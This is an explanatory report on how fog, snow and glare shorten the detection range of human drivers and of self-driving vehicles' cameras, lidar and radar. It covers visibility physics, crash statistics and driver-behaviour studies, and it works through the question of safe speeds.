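# Self-driving vehicles in fog, snow and glare: what they can see, how fast they should go, and when they should stop

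## The question, and how visibility is measured

Fog, snow and glare shorten the distance at which a driver can make out a hazard. Self-driving vehicles, which sense the road with cameras, lasers and radio waves, have a version of the same problem. A vehicle on a motorway at 100 km/h covers nearly 28 metres every second. If it enters fog in which dark objects disappear at 100 metres, and a lorry has stopped in its lane, then without braking it will hit the lorry 3.6 seconds after the lorry comes into view. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 42 of the 100 metres before braking. The remaining 58 metres are just about enough to stop in on dry asphalt, but far too few on snow.

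In January 2012, the Florida highway patrol closed a stretch of Interstate 75 for three hours before dawn because of smoke and fog. It reopened the road when the air cleared, although at least one trooper warned that the smoke could return. The smoke returned less than an hour later, and eleven people died in a 19-vehicle pile-up, according to the AAA Foundation (2017), a US road-safety research body.

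The argument that a self-driving vehicle should slow down in such weather has four steps:

1. A safe speed is one at which the stopping distance (the distance covered during the reaction time plus the distance covered while braking) is no longer than the distance at which the driver can detect a hazard.
2. Fog, snow and glare shorten the distance at which a driver can detect a hazard. Snow also lengthens the stopping distance.
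3. Cameras, lidar and radar lose range in bad weather too.
4. So a self-driving vehicle should slow down, as a careful human would.

Hardly anyone disputes the physics of step 2, but there is less agreement about how far machines can see in bad weather. On this argument, a vehicle that detects the lorry at 200 metres, in fog that hides it from people at 100, need not drive as slowly as a human. Even if the ranges were settled, people could still dispute whether a careful human's speed is the right measure, because it also matters what the drivers behind can see and how they usually drive.

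Slowing down is not always enough. When smoke mixes with fog, visibility can fall to between 1 and 3 metres, a condition that *Driving Blind* (Ashley, Strader and colleagues, 2015) calls "superfog". No useful speed is safe in superfog. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, acknowledged when its commercial service was still centred on Phoenix, Arizona, that some conditions are unfit for any driver, human or machine. It said it designs its cars to come to a safe stop when the weather gets too bad.

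### Assistance, automation and sensors

Much of what people call self-driving is driver assistance, in which a system steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system uses hardware and software to do the whole driving task, under stated conditions, without a person watching the road. Under the EU regulation on driver assistance (EUR-Lex), assistance supports a driver without replacing one, and only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from the task. In fog, a person using driver assistance must therefore still rely on their own sight, whatever the car's sensors detect, while an automated driving system has only its sensors.

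Developers design each automated driving system for a stated set of roads, speeds, weather and light, its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might take in light rain and leave out snow. When the vehicle cannot go on safely, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as parked on the shoulder. (Drafters of the new United Nations rules prefer "mitigated risk condition", as GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* records.)

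Those rules are the first global ones for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved them in June 2026, and they require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. One part, a regulation for the countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

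The vehicles carry some mix of cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record light, much as eyes do, and pick up colour, signs and brake lights. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar measures distance and relative speed with reflected radio waves, which pass through fog far better than light does but give a coarser picture. Detection range is the distance at which a given driver or sensor system reliably detects a given object in the present conditions. A vehicle also needs to recognise when its sensors are detecting less than they should, which engineers call degradation detection.

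### How fog hides an object

The water droplets in fog scatter light. *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (White and Jeffery, 1980) describes two effects of this. Droplets deflect some of the light coming from an object ahead, so it never reaches the observer. They also scatter light from elsewhere into the line of sight, which veils the object. Meteorologists call this added light airlight. The object's contrast with the background shrinks and colours fade until, at the limit of sight, everything is grey. According to the World Meteorological Organization's guide *Measurement of Visibility*, most airlight comes from air quite close to the observer, contrary to what people tend to assume.

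The extinction coefficient, s, describes how thick fog is. It is the rate per metre at which the air removes light from a beam. After x metres, a fraction exp(−s·x) of the beam remains. If s is 0.03 per metre, 22% of the light remains after 50 metres and 5% after 100.

Contrast falls along the same curve. Contrast here means the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background, so a black object against the sky starts with a contrast of 1 (leaving out the minus sign). Seen through x metres of fog the object no longer looks black, because the veil has lent it a share of the sky's brightness equal to 1 − exp(−s·x). What it still lacks is its remaining contrast, exp(−s·x). The meteorologist Koschmieder published this relation in 1924. If ε is the contrast threshold, the smallest contrast an observer can detect, the object vanishes at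 the distance V where exp(−s·V) = ε, and so

V = ln(1/ε) / s

The meteorological visual range, V, is the distance at which a dark object's contrast against the sky falls to 5%. Because ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, V = 3/s, where s is the extinction coefficient. A coefficient of 0.03 per metre therefore gives a visual range of 100 metres, as in the fog bank of the opening example.

The 5% threshold is a convention. Koschmieder proposed 2%, and WMO lists other proposals from 0.77% to 6%, and one as high as 20%. In the same fog, with an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre, thresholds of 0.77%, 2% and 20% give visibilities of 162, 130 and 54 metres. Aviation settled on 5% because runway markings stand out from the ground much less than a black object does from the sky. White and Jeffery judge it about right for drivers as well. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Meteorological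 range* fixes the same value so that the result depends on the air and not on the observer.

Once the threshold is fixed, verbal descriptions of fog can be converted into extinction coefficients. The AAA Foundation sets the upper limit of visibility in fog at five-eighths of a mile, about a kilometre. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV quotes the national weather service on the denser grades.

| Meteorological visual range | Extinction coefficient (per metre) | Description |
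|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | Upper limit of fog |
| 400 m | 0.0075 | Traffic may be affected |
| 200 m | 0.015 | Dense and dangerous |
| 100 m | 0.03 | The fog bank in the example |
| 50 m | 0.06 | Very dense; walking pace |

Meteorological visual range is a property of the air, so it can differ from the distance at which a particular object on the road can be detected. The law assumes a black object against the horizon, which has a contrast of 1. If a pedestrian's coat differs from the background by only 30%, the contrast is 0.3, and the same calculation gives 60 metres when the visual range is 100 metres. White and Jeffery still regard 3/s as broadly representative for the outlines of vehicles and pedestrians in daylight fog, which is probably about right for vehicles but too long for some pedestrians.

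Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, argue that Koschmieder's law errs in the other direction, because an observer can notice that a large object is there from much farther away than the law implies. Koschmieder's derivation assumes that the lines of sight to the object and to its background collect the same scattered light. That is true at an object's edge, or for a tiny object. When the object is large and close, much of the light that droplets deflect slightly forward still comes from the object and reaches the eye. Their example is a 6-metre boat 100 metres away in fog, which spans about 200 times the smallest angle the eye can resolve. On their account, the law describes only the distance at which an observer can make out fine detail. The argument is theoretical and includes no trials on drivers, but it suggests that 3/s is a cautious estimate of how far away a driver can notice the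 back of a lorry.

The simple formula fails at night, when people look for lights. A lamp's light weakens with the square of the distance, and fog weakens it further. Whether the eye can pick it out also depends on how bright the surroundings are. White and Jeffery estimate that in a night fog where drivers can see an ordinary rear lamp at about 150 metres, they can see the outline of an unlit vehicle at only about 50 metres.

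Instruments measure s rather than how far a person can see. The detector that White and Jeffery used beside the M4 motorway in England sent a beam through 4 metres of air and recorded how much was lost. They estimated that the resulting visual ranges were accurate to about 15%. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes the type now usual at British weather stations, which flashes a xenon strobe into a small volume of air and detects the light that scatters forward. Both types sample a few metres of air at most, so their readings represent the surrounding air only if the fog is uniform. In patchy fog, a driver may be looking through 100 metres of air with quite different visibility.

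### Snow and glare

Snow affects a road in more ways than fog does. *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, a summary by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), lists visibility distance as the only roadway effect of fog. For precipitation, it also lists pavement friction and lane obstruction. Falling snow dims and veils the view roughly as fog does, but WMO advises more care with visual ranges in snow because the relation between transmitted light and range is established for fog droplets. Snow on the ground covers lane markings, and snow on the vehicle can block a lens or a lidar window even when the air is clear.

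Snow and ice also reduce grip. The friction coefficient is the ratio of the greatest braking force to the vehicle's weight. It is high on dry asphalt, low on snow and lower on ice, and halving it doubles the braking distance from a given speed. A vehicle on packed snow may therefore have to slow down even in clear weather, when visibility extends for kilometres.

Glare from a low sun, or from its reflection off a wet road, sends so much light into an eye or a camera that the receptors reach their limit and differences in brightness disappear, an effect called saturation. Because glare doesn't block light, the extinction coefficient can be close to zero, and a roadside visibility sensor would report excellent conditions even when a driver can see almost nothing ahead.

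### What the crash figures count

Weather-related crashes in the United States averaged 744,911 a year from 2019 to 2023, according to the latest official figures from FHWA. They made up 12% of all crashes and killed 3,807 people a year, 9% of road deaths. About 77% of these crashes happened in rain and 18% in freezing precipitation such as snow and sleet. Low visibility, from fog, smoke, dust or blowing snow, accounted for only 4% of the crashes but 13% of the deaths, 488 a year. Low-visibility crashes therefore killed roughly three times as many people per crash as weather-related crashes overall. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, counted 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024, including 2,455 in rain and 365 in snow or sleet.

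FHWA now counts a crash as weather-related only if there was bad weather in the air at the time. Its older figures, in *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, were 22% of crashes and 16% of deaths for 2005 to 2014, but they included crashes on slick pavement under a clear sky. The fall to 12% is therefore not evidence that driving in bad weather has become safer. Neither definition includes sun glare.

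A crash classed as "weather-related" was not necessarily caused by the weather. Ashley and colleagues found fog, smoke or dust present at about 600 fatal crashes a year in US records for 1994 to 2011. When they kept only crashes for which weather was also recorded as obscuring the driver's vision, they counted about 88 deaths a year. The true figure very likely lies between the two counts. Police forms in Mississippi and Montana had no field for obscured vision, and the stricter count missed a 72-vehicle pile-up in smoke and fog in Florida that killed five.

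Working out the risk per mile from a share of crashes also requires knowing exposure, the amount of driving people do in each kind of weather. Low-visibility crashes are about half a percent of all US crashes. The risk per mile in low visibility would be average if half a percent of all driving took place in those conditions, but five times the average if only a tenth of a percent did.

In *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes*, Stevens, Schreck and colleagues (2019) matched 125,012 fatal crashes with weather radar and compared each with the usual frequency of rain or snow at that place, hour and season. Precipitation was falling at 7.7% of the crashes but only 5.8% of the time, which makes a fatal crash 34% more likely while it falls. In heavy precipitation the risk was about two and a half times normal. These are risks per hour, not per mile. If people put off trips in a downpour,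 the increase in risk for those who still drive is larger than these figures.

Such averages obscure the difference in crash risk between snow and rain. *Precipitation Effects on Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2016) put the relative risk of a crash in Iowa at 1.69 during precipitation overall, but as high as 3.7 when it was frozen and as low as 1.1 when it was liquid. Yet NHTSA's monthly figures for 2024 show the fewest fatal crashes per mile in January and February. Most miles in those months are not driven on snow, so a national average per mile is a poor measure of the risk on snow.

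Fog has been studied less. SWOV describes the research on it as generally older and knows of no recent review. A Finnish study, *Accident risk of road and weather conditions on different road types* (2019), comes closest to properly accounting for exposure in bad weather. It compared 10,646 crashes on main roads with the time traffic spent in each condition. The relative risk was highest in icy rain and on slippery surfaces. Motorways were the safest roads overall, but poor weather and road conditions multiplied the risk there more than on other main roads.

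## What human drivers see and do in fog, snow and glare

A driver in fog sees less of the road but still has to judge the car's speed and the distance to other vehicles. Drivers peering into fog have little attention to spare for the speedometer, so they judge speed largely by how fast the scene seems to move.

### Judging speed

For years, many researchers blamed fast driving in fog on an illusion. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, argued that drivers in fog think they are going far more slowly than they are, and so speed up. The Independent's *Fog fools drivers into going faster* (1998) describes their two experiments, which used a simulated view of a road. In the first, people judged that misty and foggy scenes were moving more slowly than clear ones. In the second, people tried to hold set speeds along a winding road, and drove faster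 as the view changed from clear to misty to foggy.

The simulated fog was the weak point, because it reduced contrast equally for near and distant objects. In *Foggy perception slows us down*, Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) pointed out that this is how a misted windscreen affects contrast, not fog. Light from every object crosses the same layer of mist on a windscreen, but fog fills the space between the driver and the object, so contrast falls with distance, as in Koschmieder's law. In the moderate fog they simulated, the road 5 metres ahead kept 61% of its contrast and an object 30 metres ahead kept 5%. In the uniform version, which had the same average contrast over the whole picture, everything kept 72%.

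Twelve drivers compared pairs of moving scenes on a screen that filled almost their whole field of view. On average, a scene in severe fog moving at 41.7 km/h seemed as fast as a clear scene at 65 km/h. A scene with uniformly reduced contrast had to move at about 95 km/h to seem as fast. Ten other drivers practised holding 40, 60 and 90 km/h in clear conditions, using a readout to correct their speed, then tried to reproduce those speeds without it. These are the speeds they produced, averaged over the three targets.

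| Visibility | Mean speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Clear | 85.1 |
| Moderate fog (visual range 30 m) | 77.3 |
| Severe fog (visual range 10 m) | 70.9 |
| Moderate uniform contrast loss | 93.6 |
| Severe uniform contrast loss | 101.3 |

Realistic fog made drivers feel they were going faster, so they slowed down, while the equivalent of a misted windscreen made them speed up. Pretto and colleagues think this happens because the road beside the car, at the edge of the visual field, seems to move quickly, while the distant road, near the centre, hardly seems to move. Fog hides the distant road, so drivers see mostly the faster motion nearby. They tested this with an artificial "anti-fog" that hid near objects and left distant ones clear. Drivers aiming for 60 km/h averaged 67.9 in clear air, 53.1 in fog and 104.4 in anti-fog. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from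 the fog*, finds the explanation plausible but notes that the distinction between near and far, or between the lower and upper parts of the view, might matter more than that between edge and centre.

Pretto and colleagues' result is the better guide to real fog because their fog was more realistic. But the experiment tested how drivers perceive speed rather than how cautious they are. The drivers had a target speed, the road was straight and empty, and nothing could appear in front of them. They also drove too fast in clear air, at 85 km/h when the targets averaged 63, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The illusion is far too weak to keep anyone safe, because at 70.9 km/h a car covers nearly 20 metres in a second, twice the visual range in the severe fog.

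It is also uncertain whether people in real cars speed up when contrast falls uniformly. *Blind haste* (De Bellis, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment on a closed road in which drivers who could not see the speedometer slowed down under uniformly reduced contrast. Perhaps they noticed that they could not see well. By contrast, in the paper's own data, which cover 1.2 million vehicle movements on 71 streets in Zurich, the share of drivers exceeding the limit by more than 5 km/h was about 7 percentage points higher in fog. However, the fog readings were taken at the airport once every three hours, so the fog on the streets may have been thin or absent.

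### Judging distance

Fog also makes objects look farther away, because people take faintness as a sign of distance. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier fog-chamber experiments in which people overestimated distances by 20 to 30% in daytime fog and 55 to 60% at night. A driver who makes the night-time error thinks a car 50 metres ahead is nearly 80 metres away, and is likely to brake late.

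In those experiments, people stated the distance aloud in metres or feet, which most of us do badly. Dong and colleagues instead asked 20 volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets to move a ball in clear air until it seemed as far away as another ball in fog. The volunteers still placed the ball farther away as the fog thickened, but the difference from clear air was reliable only in the thickest fog, which had a visual range of about 50 metres. The error therefore probably matters most in dense fog, where drivers have the least margin for error.

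### Speeds and gaps on the M4

Through the winter of 1977/78, White and Jeffery used wire loops under the eastbound M4 motorway to record each vehicle's speed and the time since the one before it. The loops were 200 metres beyond a fog detector. The visual range was below 400 metres for 66 hours in total, but it never fell below 150 metres by day.

Daytime speeds barely changed until the visual range fell to about 200 metres. At about that point, traffic sped up by some 5 km/h over its clear-weather average of around 100 km/h. White and Jeffery suggest that drivers may have overestimated how far they could see, but they could not test this. In thicker fog, speeds dropped quickly. The average over the three lanes was about 76 km/h at a visual range of 153 metres, compared with 103 km/h in clear air.

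A driver travelling at 76 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard stops in about 65 metres on dry asphalt, or about 95 metres with half the grip. White and Jeffery therefore concluded that most drivers could stop within the distance they could see, although some of the fastest drivers and some heavy lorries could not.

Drivers were less careful about the gap to the vehicle in front. In clear daylight, 14% of vehicles in the slow lane followed within two seconds, the minimum that the Highway Code then recommended for good conditions. At a visual range of 153 metres, the share was 33%. It rose from 19% to 42% in the middle lane and from 14% to 37% in the fast lane. The worst case was the middle lane at night, where 46% followed within two seconds and the most common gap was three-quarters of a second, or less than 13 metres at just under 60 km/h.

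Even the finding about speed holds only for fairly thin fog. White and Jeffery cite an earlier M4 study by Sumner, Baguley and Burton (1977), which included fog with a visual range of about 50 metres. In fog that thick, a very high proportion of drivers could not have stopped within the distance they could see.

### Lights and outlines at night

Tail lights carry farther than a car's outline in night fog because their light crosses the fog only once. In the dark only headlamps light the car's body, and their light has to cross the fog twice, out and back, while the droplets scatter some of it straight into the driver's eyes. A driver can see a tail lamp if enough of its light reaches the eye, up to the distance V at which

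I · exp(−s·V) / V² = E

Here I is the lamp's intensity in candela, s is the extinction coefficient and E is the weakest illumination the eye can detect. According to a formula that White and Jeffery take from work on pilots, E falls by a factor of almost five each time the background becomes ten times darker, so a lamp is visible from farther away at night than by day. In daylight, unlike at night, drivers can see a vehicle's outline before its ordinary rear lamps in all but the thickest fog.

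Making a lamp much brighter increases the distance at which drivers can see it, but by a much smaller factor. If the visual range is 150 metres and the background brightness is 1 candela per square metre, which is fairly dark, then by these formulas an ordinary 2-candela rear lamp disappears at about 175 metres. A 200-candela fog lamp, which is a hundred times as bright, disappears at about 340 metres, roughly twice as far.

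This difference can mislead a driver who chooses a speed by the lights ahead. In the night fog described earlier, tail lights are visible at 150 metres and unlit outlines at 50. An alert driver on dry asphalt could stop in time for the lights from about 130 km/h, but could stop in time for an unlit car, a fallen load or a pedestrian only from about 65 km/h. White and Jeffery suggest that the driver at the head of a queue, who has no lights to follow, and the drivers behind may judge how far they can see very differently.

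### Why drivers follow closely

Drivers on the M4 followed much more closely than was necessary to keep the vehicle ahead in sight. In *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (2012), Saffarian, Happee and de Winter used a driving simulator to look for the reason. Twenty-seven people followed a car travelling at 80 km/h, in fog that hid it beyond about 35 metres. In some sessions a controller set the following distance, while the participants steered and rated how risky the situation felt.

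In clear weather, participants felt less at risk as the gap to the car ahead grew, and their rating fell to 5% on a scale of 0 to 100% when the gap was 161 metres. In fog, they felt least at risk, at 28%, when the car was 26 metres ahead, and the rating rose to 38% once the car had disappeared. Losing sight of the car also made steering harder. Participants moved the wheel about twice as much when the car was 161 metres ahead as when it was 21 metres ahead. When they controlled the pedals themselves, they followed at an average of 26 metres in fog and 59 metres in clear weather.

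Following closely may also help a driver notice sooner that the car ahead is braking. In *The influence of fog on motion discrimination thresholds in car following*, Caro, Cavallo and colleagues asked 12 people in a simulator to press a button when the car ahead began to get closer or farther away. Participants took about a quarter of a second longer to respond when fog hid the car's outline and left only its lights visible. In a pilot study with six people at 50 km/h, following at 23 metres instead of 32 shortened reaction times by about as much as it shortened the time gap to the car ahead, but this did not hold at other distances.

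Saffarian and colleagues conclude that close following in fog is not irrational, and that drivers should slow down instead of dropping back. This advice is reasonable as long as the car in front slows down normally. If that car hits something and stops instantly, a gap of 26 metres at 80 km/h is too short to avoid a crash, because the car behind travels 33 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

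### Thicker fog and pile-ups

Newer measurements from Virginia cover thick daytime fog, which the M4 study missed. *Investigation of Driver Speed Choice and Crash Characteristics During Low Visibility Events* (McCann and Fontaine, 2016) compared speeds on a mountain stretch of Interstate 77 with a "safe speed", at which a driver could stop within the visible distance. The following figures are for the foggiest of the study's three measuring points.

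| Visibility (m) | Safe speed (km/h) | Mean speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 197 or more | 105 (the speed limit) | 107 |
| 151–197 | 89 | 100 |
| 110–151 | 72 | 98 |
| 76–110 | 56 | 93 |
| 47–76 | 40 | 82 |
| Under 47 | Below 40 | 71 |

Drivers slowed down, but by much less than the loss of visibility required. At least 74% exceeded the safe speed in every band of fog, and more than 90% did so where the safe speed was 72 km/h or lower.

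McCann and Fontaine's safe speed is cautious because it allows 2.5 seconds for reaction and assumes braking about half as hard as a car can manage on dry asphalt. An alert driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs about 94 metres to stop from 98 km/h, which is less than the visibility in the 110–151 metre band. From 82 km/h the same driver needs about 72 metres, which is more than the visibility in nearly all of the 47–76 metre band. Under these less cautious assumptions, the Virginia data agree with the British data that a typical driver can stop in time when visibility is well above 100 metres but not when it is much below that. Drivers on this stretch probably need more visibility than these figures suggest, because the road runs downhill and is often damp in fog.

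On Interstate 64, also in Virginia, drivers slowed down even less in fog. McCann and Fontaine suggest that this is because amber lights along the road's edges come on in fog and because many of the drivers are commuters who know the road well. They also cite a simulator study by Brooks and colleagues (2011), in which drivers went slowly enough to stay in lane but often too fast to have stopped in time. If drivers set their speed partly by how easily they can steer, lights that make the lane easier to follow may remove a reason to slow down.

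*Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) found that average speeds on Interstate 4 in Florida fell by only 5 km/h in fog, compared with 12 km/h in rain. Its "fog" included any dry-weather visibility below 2 kilometres, so much of it would have given drivers no reason to slow down. The average time between vehicles rose by a quarter of a second in fog. This could still be consistent with the M4 findings, because the average can rise while more drivers follow closely, if the gaps between groups of vehicles grow. The spread of the gaps increased by nearly four seconds, which would fit such bunching.

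In March 2013, a 95-vehicle chain-reaction crash in fog killed three people on the stretch of Interstate 77 that McCann and Fontaine studied. In such pile-ups, the first collision leaves vehicles standing in the road, and drivers behind see them too late to stop, hit them and become obstacles themselves. McCann and Fontaine's records for 2010 to 2014 include 58 crashes in low visibility. Of these, 26 happened on a single day in March 2013, and 42 of the police descriptions mentioned slow or stopped traffic ahead. In low visibility, 91% of crashes on this stretch involved more than one vehicle, compared with 47% in clear conditions. Culham describes a similar chain of crashes that involved 87 vehicles on Highway 401 in Canada in 1999.

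McCann and Fontaine also estimated how much traffic used the road in each band of visibility, which national crash statistics don't record. Crashes per mile driven were about 8.5 times as frequent in low visibility as in clear conditions. A few very bad days account for much of that figure, so it is a poor estimate of the added risk on an ordinary foggy morning.

### Snow

There is less evidence on how drivers judge speed and distance in snow. In *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired* (2021), Hecht, Brendel and colleagues showed people an approaching object, hid it after a second or so, and asked them to press a button when it would have reached them. Simulated snowfall made people press earlier, and a uniform haze made them press later. Pressing early errs on the side of safety, but the task involved no driving. Hecht and colleagues also cite Canadian records in which the risk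 of injury stayed 87% above normal during snowfall, while the extra risk in rain dropped from 90% to 50%.

On the road, drivers seem to allow for snow to some extent. *Analysis of Car-Following Behaviors under Different Conditions*, an experiment at a tunnel entrance in Shanghai, found that drivers in dense traffic left longer gaps in snow than in sunshine, and longer still in rain. When traffic flowed freely, the weather made little difference.

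Grip is harder to judge than visibility because a driver often can't see it. McCann and Fontaine's review describes a Finnish motorway whose speed limit signs changed with the weather. The signs worked best when drivers could not easily detect the bad conditions, which suggests that they would otherwise have driven too fast. Drivers on Interstate 80 in Wyoming only partly followed similar signs, slowing by about 5 to 7 km/h for every 10 km/h cut in the limit during snow, rain or ice.

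### Bright sun

In *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight*, Redelmeier and Raza (2017) studied 11,539 patients admitted to Canada's largest trauma hospital after crashes between 1995 and 2014. They compared the weather during each crash with the weather at the same place and hour one week earlier and one week later, which rules out differences between roads, seasons and times of day as explanations. The risk of a life-threatening crash was 16% higher in bright sunlight (95% confidence interval 9 to 24%).

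Glare may not be the main reason for the extra risk, which was present all day and greatest in the early afternoon, when the sun is usually too high to shine into a driver's eyes. The hospital records also didn't include the direction of travel, so Redelmeier and Raza could not check whether drivers had been facing the sun. They propose that bright, clear air creates an illusion in which distant scenery looks close and the car seems to move slowly, so drivers speed up. Good weather may also make people complacent. It may bring more people out too, although the extra risk was not confined to weekends or summer, when leisure trips are most common. The study is good evidence that sunny weather is less safe than it seems, but weak evidence about driving into a low sun.

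### The typical driver and the careful one

Typical drivers are therefore a reasonable guide to speed in thin daytime fog but a poor one in thick fog, and they are a poor guide to following distance in both. The studies contain much less about careful drivers. The clearest example is one volunteer in Saffarian and colleagues' simulator, who drove at about 40 km/h in the fog while the car ahead pulled away at 80 or more. He said afterwards that he wanted to be able to stop if an obstacle appeared. His speed was low enough for that, because an alert driver on dry asphalt can stop from 40 km/h in about 26 metres, and the car ahead vanished at 35 metres. Stopping from 80 km/h takes about 70 metres.

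Saffarian and colleagues excluded his session from their analysis because he had stopped following the car and ended up about 4.5 kilometres behind it. An automated driving system that copied the other participants would have driven too fast to stop for an obstacle in that fog. One that copied him could have stopped, but on a real motorway much faster traffic would have been coming up behind it.

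## What fog, snow and glare do to cameras, lidar and radar

Whether an automated vehicle has to drive as slowly as that volunteer depends on how far away its sensors can detect an obstacle. Cameras, lidar and radar lose different amounts of range in the same weather, mainly because they use very different wavelengths. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), most car lidars use 0.905 or 1.55 micrometres, and car radars use about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are roughly 1 to 40 micrometres in size (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026, *FogDrive*), so most are larger than the light wavelengths and all are at least a hundred times smaller than the radar wavelength.

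### How a camera loses an object in fog

A camera focuses light from the scene onto an array of pixels, each of which measures the brightness of one small part of the view. Fog adds airlight to each pixel, as it does to a human driver's view. Panwar and colleagues calculate the result for a simulated camera by applying Koschmieder's law to every pixel:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−s·d)

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, s is the extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the object. As d grows, t shrinks towards zero and every pixel approaches the same value, A.

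Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 30% darker than the background and s is 0.03 per metre, as in the fog bank of the opening example. The difference is 6.7% at 50 metres and 1.5% at 100 metres. If the fog is at level 150 in a picture with 256 brightness levels, those differences are about ten levels and two levels. Random noise in a pixel can easily amount to a level or two, so at 100 metres the coat starts to become hard to distinguish from the noise. Recording brightness in finer steps helps only up to a point, because the number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average, the count varies by about 100, or 1%, from one picture to the next. Averaging over many pixels reduces this noise, so a camera may still detect a lorry in fog, because it covers more pixels, where it would miss a child with the same contrast.

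Software called an object detector searches the picture for things it has learned to recognise, such as cars, and gives each candidate a confidence score. The system discards candidates that score below a set threshold. Fog weakens an object's edges, which lowers its score. If the score falls below the threshold, the output is the same as if the object were not there.

In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) tested a camera, a lidar and a radar on a fixed stand in an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. They drove a white compact SUV towards the sensors from 20 metres away, at 15 to 20 km/h. They repeated the runs in dry air, in rain of 16 and 98 millimetres an hour, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres, both in light and in darkness. To detect the car in the camera images, they used YOLOv5, trained on pictures of real traffic. In daytime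 fog, its confidence in the car came close to the dry-weather level only at short distances. In darkness it often missed the car, although nearly half of its training pictures showed night scenes. The only light in the dark runs came from the car itself, so a camera on a vehicle with headlamps would probably do better at night, at least in clear air.

This fog was much thicker than most road fog. Contrast depends only on the product of s and d, so 20 metres of the test fog reduces an object's contrast as much as 250 metres of fog with a visual range of 100 metres. The test is good evidence of how a camera fails, but it doesn't give a detection range for a motorway.

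Software can also remove some of the haze before the detector searches the picture, although this amplifies noise as well as contrast. Panwar and colleagues found that training the detector on foggy pictures worked better than removing the haze. They used about 133,000 simulated frames, each in clear air and at visual ranges of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Standard measures of how closely a cleaned-up picture matches the clear original poorly predicted whether the cleaning would help the detector.

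### Water, snow and sun on the lens

Water or snow on a lens blocks or bends light even when visibility is good. K-Radar is a collection of camera, lidar and radar recordings from Korean roads. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted its 58 driving sequences by how much of the camera's view was blocked. The view was clear in 21 sequences, partly blocked in 28, and completely hidden by snow, rain or fog in the other 9. K-Radar deliberately includes a lot of bad weather, so blocked views are far more common in it than in ordinary driving. Wipers also help keep the view clear for a camera behind a windscreen.

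Exposed sensors need their own cleaning equipment. In October 2025, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* described an automated cleaning system with heating elements, meant to keep the sensors clear so that the vehicle doesn't have to pull over. Waymo published no figures for how much snow or spray the system can handle. Cleaning removes only what sticks to the sensor, not the fog or snow between the sensor and an obstacle.

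A low sun saturates a camera because its light releases more electrons in the pixels than they can hold. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the faintest light it can record in one picture. If a pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons and has noise of 5 electrons, the ratio is 2,000 to 1. A shorter exposure keeps the sky from saturating the pixels but leaves a pedestrian in the shade too dark to detect. Many car cameras therefore combine a long exposure with a short one. If the short exposure lasts a hundredth as long, the ratio in this example rises to 200,000 to 1.

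Combining exposures cannot remove stray light inside the lens. Glass surfaces, dust and water drops scatter some of the sunlight across the picture, which lowers contrast as fog does. A dirty lens therefore does the most harm when the vehicle is driving towards the sun. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) lists strong light with fog, haze and sandstorms among the conditions that severely reduce visibility. Sezgin and colleagues did not test a low sun, and there is much less evidence on how much glare shortens a camera's detection range than on how much fog does.

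Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that objects give off, mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. They work in complete darkness, headlamps do not dazzle them, and a warm pedestrian stands out against a cold road. Their performance in fog depends on droplet size, because their wavelengths fall within the range of droplet sizes. Fog with large droplets can weaken heat radiation about as much as visible light. Cargo that has fallen onto the road is hard to detect in any weather if it is at the same temperature as the road.

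### Why lidar loses range so quickly

A lidar pulse takes 667 nanoseconds to reach an object 100 metres away and return. The lidar sends pulses in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the points that reflected its light.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog on the way to an object, and the echo crosses it again on the way back. Each crossing of a distance R leaves a fraction exp(−s·R) of the light, so the lidar receives exp(−2s·R) of the echo it would get in clear air. With s at 0.03 per metre, that is 5% for an object 50 metres away and 0.25% for one at 100 metres. A camera keeps 22% and 5% of the contrast at those distances, because daylight reflected from the object crosses the fog only once.

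The detection range also depends on how much echo the lidar has to spare. In clear air, the echo from a surface that fills the beam weakens with the square of the distance. If a lidar can just detect a certain target at a distance R₀ in clear air, it can detect the same target in fog up to the distance R at which

exp(−2s·R) / R² = 1 / R₀²

A lidar with a clear-air range of 200 metres would reach about 48 metres in the fog bank of the opening example. In fog twice as thick, with a visual range of 50 metres, it would reach about 31 metres. A laser ten times as powerful would extend the lidar's range to more than 600 metres in clear air, but to only about 72 metres in the fog bank.

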